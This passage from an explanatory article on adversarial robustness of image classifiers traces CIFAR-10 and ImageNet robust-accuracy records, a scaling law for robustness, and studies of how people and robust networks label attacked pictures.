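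Giving unaltered pictures more weight in the mixture raised standard accuracy further, to 94.6%, but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 to 46.6%. For the smaller ResNet-18, the same change raised standard accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and robust accuracy from 43.5% to 44.9%, so that network had not yet reached the point where improving one meant lowering the other.

### Adversarial examples that improve standard accuracy

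Training on adversarial examples can also make a network more accurate on ordinary pictures. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, did this on ImageNet with a method called AdvProp. AdvProp changes batch normalization, a step in many networks that rescales internal values using their mean and variance over a batch of pictures. Ordinary and attacked pictures produce different statistics, so a single set of normalization layers is a compromise between them.

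AdvProp uses separate normalization layers for ordinary and adversarial images, which share the network's other weights. For each batch, it creates adversarial images using their normalization layers, then trains the network on both kinds together, each through its own layers. After training, the network classifies images using only the normalization layers for ordinary images.

AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, a version with blur, noise and similar damage. With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet without extra data, more than a network with 9.4 times as many weights that had trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Larger networks gained more from the method. AdvProp takes much more computing time than normal training, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that accuracy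 dropped severely when the training was simply shortened to compensate.

AdvProp does not contradict the trade-off theorems, because it aims for standard accuracy and the final network does not use the layers fitted to adversarial examples. Those layers let the network learn from adversarial examples without having to treat them exactly like ordinary images. Standard accuracy therefore falls when the same network, with the same normalization, has to classify both kinds of image correctly, not simply because the training set includes adversarial examples.

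## The slow rise of robust accuracy and where it may stop

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 rose from 44% in 2017 to 75% in 2025. Better training methods produced the early gains, and additional pictures, most of them artificial, produced most of the later ones. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to such progress and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They also found that people score about 90% on attacked pictures, because some attacks change what a picture shows. If both figures are right, no classifier that labels pictures as people do will come close to 100% on this benchmark. But the best networks are about 15 points below that limit, and most of their errors are on pictures that people can recognize.

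### Eight years of scores on CIFAR-10

The last row of the table comes from a 2025 paper, and the others come from the April 2026 version of the RobustBench leaderboard. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is the factor that multiplies their width.

| Year | What was new | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with several attack steps | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
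| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabeled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, with extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated pictures instead of photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million pictures from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
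| 2023 | Altered architecture | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Network and dataset sizes chosen with a scaling law | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse added to the previous network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 73.1% (first reported as 75.3%) |
| 2025 | Transformer with very long training | ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The networks in the first two rows have the same design, so the 9-point gain came from training, though the TRADES loss may not account for all of it. In 2020, Rice and colleagues used the original method but stopped training before robust overfitting set in, and their network reached 53.4%, although it was twice as wide.

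Progress then almost stopped for networks trained only on the original 50,000 pictures. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.1% in 2020, and the best such network on the leaderboard, from 2024, reaches 58.1%. Every network above 58.1% used extra photographs or generated pictures. Carmon and colleagues started this in 2019 with robust self-training, described earlier, in which an ordinary network labels additional photographs.

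Larger networks helped most when they also had more training images. When training with extra photographs, Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 62.8% to 65.9% by replacing WideResNet-28-10 with WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights. But with one million generated images, the still larger WideResNet-106-16 scored only 0.4 points higher than WideResNet-70-16.

In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained networks with 100 million generated pictures and no outside photographs. Even a small ResNet-18 reached 58.5% robust accuracy, slightly more than any network on the leaderboard trained on the original pictures alone. The quality of the generated pictures also mattered. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with those 100 million pictures had 87.5% standard and 63.4% robust accuracy. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the same design with 20 million pictures from a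 better generator, and it reached 92.4% standard and 67.3% robust accuracy.

Generated pictures help even though these generators learned from the same 50,000 training pictures, and RobustBench does not count their output as extra data. A generator adds no new information about horses, but it supplies so many variations that the classifier has little chance to memorize individual pictures. The generator and the classifier together form one learning procedure whose only input is the original training set. The 2023 result therefore shows that 50,000 pictures contain enough information for at least 70.7% robust accuracy. The theorems on sample size apply to every learning procedure, so any limit they set for a training set like this one must be higher than that.

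### Records that fell and the current best

The 75.3% robust accuracy reported for MeanSparse in 2024 was too high. MeanSparse takes a trained network and flattens small variations of its internal values around their averages, because attacks rely on these variations more than ordinary classification does. The flattened parts have zero slope, so this step can also hide the gradient from attacks. An attack that used an approximate gradient for the step lowered robust accuracy to 73.1%, below the unmodified network's 73.7%. For another CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy with MeanSparse fell from 72.1% to 68.9%, compared with 71.1% for the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows a fall from 44.8% to 42.3%, again just below the unmodified network. Bunzel still quoted the uncorrected 75.28% in July 2026.

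An earlier record would have fallen in the same way. In 2021, researchers took a network with 66.6% robust accuracy and added a block that solves a differential equation. AutoAttack measured the modified network's robust accuracy at 71.3%, higher than any other network would reach before 2024, but image changes computed for the original network reduced it to 64.2%. Croce and colleagues had invited such tailored attacks to keep designers from fitting their defenses to AutoAttack.

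The highest score in the table, 74.97% under AutoAttack, is not on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* with a transformer that has about as many weights as WideResNet-70-16. Its standard accuracy of 95.76% is close to the 96.0% of a normally trained WideResNet-28-10. Nobody appears to have tested the transformer with a tailored attack, but it uses a standard design with no added step that would hide gradients.

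Most of its advantage came from long training. A smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 71.3% after 2,000 passes and 72.5% after 6,000. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.2% after 2,000 passes and 75.0% after 10,000. A pass probably means 50,000 pictures, as in the work that Wu and colleagues followed, so the longest run would have drawn about 500 million pictures, with repetition, from a pool of 50 million.

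Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and training time fixed, which isolates the effect of the data better than comparing successive records does. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step attack weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
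| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points. Transformers need more data than WideResNets, so the gain for a WideResNet would probably be smaller.

With this much data, giving robustness more weight no longer improved robust accuracy. Raising the TRADES parameter β from 2 to 6 lowered ViT-B/2's standard accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%. In the 2019 experiments, which covered a wider range of β, raising β had clearly increased robust accuracy.

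In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting their networks. For example, the transformer of Wu and colleagues is better but is missing from the leaderboard.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, robust accuracy has risen faster in recent years. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 47.6% for XCiT-L12, a transformer, and estimates that adversarial training lowers the standard accuracy of such networks by about 10 points. By early 2024 the record was about 59.6%.

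Larger and newer designs account for part of this rise. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of four robust networks on the same 1,000 pictures.

| Network | Type | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
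| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L is nearly as robust as Swin-L, so a network does not have to be a transformer to do well. The training recipes also differed, so the table does not show how much of the difference in robustness comes from the recipe and how much from size.

A much larger jump came from scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a transformer with one billion weights on more than a billion pictures from the web. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. The web pictures had captions instead of class labels, so the transformer learned to match each attacked picture to its caption, which a fixed text network had turned into a list of numbers.

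Adversarial training at this size would normally take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues did most of it on pictures reduced to 112 × 112 pixels, with one attack step each, and finished with a short period at full size with three steps. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the pictures in the first stage cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. The large network also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points against ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in its training. This result reflects both more data and a larger network, because web photographs add new information, while pictures from a generator trained on the benchmark itself do not.

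### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach can go on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a network extracts from generated and real pictures. An FID of 0 means these statistics match exactly, and the best generator had an FID of 1.65.

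With N for the number of weights, D for the number of training pictures and q = 1 + FID, their main fit is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89·q^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48·q^0.16

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The loss is the TRADES loss on attacked test pictures, so it also reflects standard accuracy. The accuracy is measured under a 40-step attack and is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The first term of the loss shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends only on the quality of the pictures, so a larger network or more pictures of the same quality can't reduce it.

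For the record network of 2024, N is 366 million, D is 500 million (with some repeats) and the FID is about 1.65. The three terms are then 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to 0.695 and correspond to 73.6% robust accuracy. That figure is for a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and it is about a point lower than the network's 73.7% under AutoAttack would imply. Making both the network and the dataset ten times as large would take 100 times as much computing and add only about 4 points.

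The third term sets the ceiling on robust accuracy, which is about 70% for a generator with an FID of 14.3, 84% for the best generator in the study and 90% for a perfect one. The 90% figure therefore assumes an unlimited supply of perfect images and a network of unlimited size.

At the scales Bartoldson and colleagues could test, the law predicted the losses for two generators that they had left out of the fit. It also implied that the 2023 record network was too large for its dataset, and that networks and datasets should grow at about the same rate. A WideResNet-82-8 with less than a third as many weights reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same training compute, compared with 70.7% for the 2023 network.

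Predictions far beyond those scales are much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is about 700 million times what the record network needed. The estimate is very sensitive to the target accuracy. According to the fitted formula, 10³⁰ operations with perfect pictures would give 88.7%, while reaching 88.0% would take about one-eightieth as much computing.

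The estimated ceiling depends on the type of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula, whose lowest possible loss is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a ceiling of 87%. They also fitted a simple power law, which has no ceiling, to the results from one good generator. At 10²⁵ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, or 88% accuracy. For the same pictures, the main formula never predicts a loss below 0.56, or accuracy above 84%. The experiments were too small to tell which formula is right, so they do not establish that a ceiling exists.

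An FID of 0 is also an imperfect stand-in for unlimited real data, because a generator that copied the training pictures would score close to 0 and add nothing. Finally, the law describes only WideResNets trained with one version of TRADES. The transformer of Wu and colleagues beat the record WideResNet with about the same number of training pictures, counting repeats, but only a sixth as many different ones. A better design can therefore change the curve, so the law is best read as a forecast of what the methods of 2024 would achieve with more computing.

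### People and the attacked pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling was real and that the attacks caused it by changing what some pictures show. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people and the language model GPT-4 assigned each of these attacked pictures to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then did the same for the original pictures.

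The three people labeled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. If they had been right on all of the other 7,371 pictures, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.5%. GPT-4's would have been 85.3%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the picture now seemed to show an animal or object of another class. The rest of the invalid pictures no longer showed anything clearly.

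The study is small, and the three people belonged to the research team and had no special training for the task. The pictures are only 32 pixels on a side. The three also misidentified some of the originals, so the attacks did not cause all of their errors. But the test for validity is lenient. If a picture looked equally like a horse and a dog, and all four picked one of the two at random, at least two would be right 11 times out of 16. The attacks were also aimed at the network, and an attack aimed at a person might lower human accuracy further, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. The match between the human 90.5% and the predicted ceiling of 90% could therefore be a coincidence.

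The benchmark's definition of robust accuracy assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label. By a rough count, 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, are invalid because they break this assumption. A classifier can score on them only by keeping the original label, such as "horse" for a picture that now shows a dog, so a classifier that labels pictures as people do would lose these points. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the human average rises to 96.5%.

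The network's robust error of 26.3% consists of 7.3 points on invalid pictures and 19.0 points on valid ones. By this count, almost three quarters of the remaining error is on pictures that people or GPT-4 could still label.

The study also weakens the earlier argument that the classes are separated because no change within the budget alters the label people give. For about 3% of the test set, most participants thought the attacked picture showed another class, so human vision is not perfectly robust at this budget. This does not prove that the classes overlap, since real photographs may never look like those attacked pictures.

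Deleting the 727 pictures would not repair the benchmark permanently, because the attack generates them for a particular network. An attack can fool a weak network with changes that mean nothing to a person, but it has to alter features that people also use to fool a more robust one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The share of invalid pictures may therefore grow as networks become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues call for attacks that must keep the picture true to its label, but enforcing this would require some way to check what people see.

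Attacks used in training may also produce pictures that no longer clearly match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step attack used in training to one test picture of a horse, and the result looked to people like a dog, a horse or something between the two. If the attack changes training pictures in this way, the network has to learn to label pictures that partly show a dog as "horse". This could lower standard accuracy by teaching the network to ignore real signs of a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how common such pictures are.

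### Do robust networks categorize as people do?

If attacks on robust networks sometimes fool people too, these networks might be coming to classify pictures as people do. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published a test of this idea on ImageNet. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, with one labeling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures, covering all six pairs of the four networks in the ImageNet table. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

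On the pictures designed for it, each network agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine people matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and only one could match a person's choice. It is more informative that no network did better than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that judged pictures as people do agreed with them about 86% of the time, even on pictures designed to expose it.

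Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These networks therefore sort pictures partly as people do. The gap with people may be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the search selected pictures on which robust networks disagree.

Among the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between a network's agreement with people and its robust accuracy, standard accuracy or size. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training pictures, and the search could go much farther. A network could therefore match the human score on the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet benchmark and still place the boundary between a lion and a race car differently from people.
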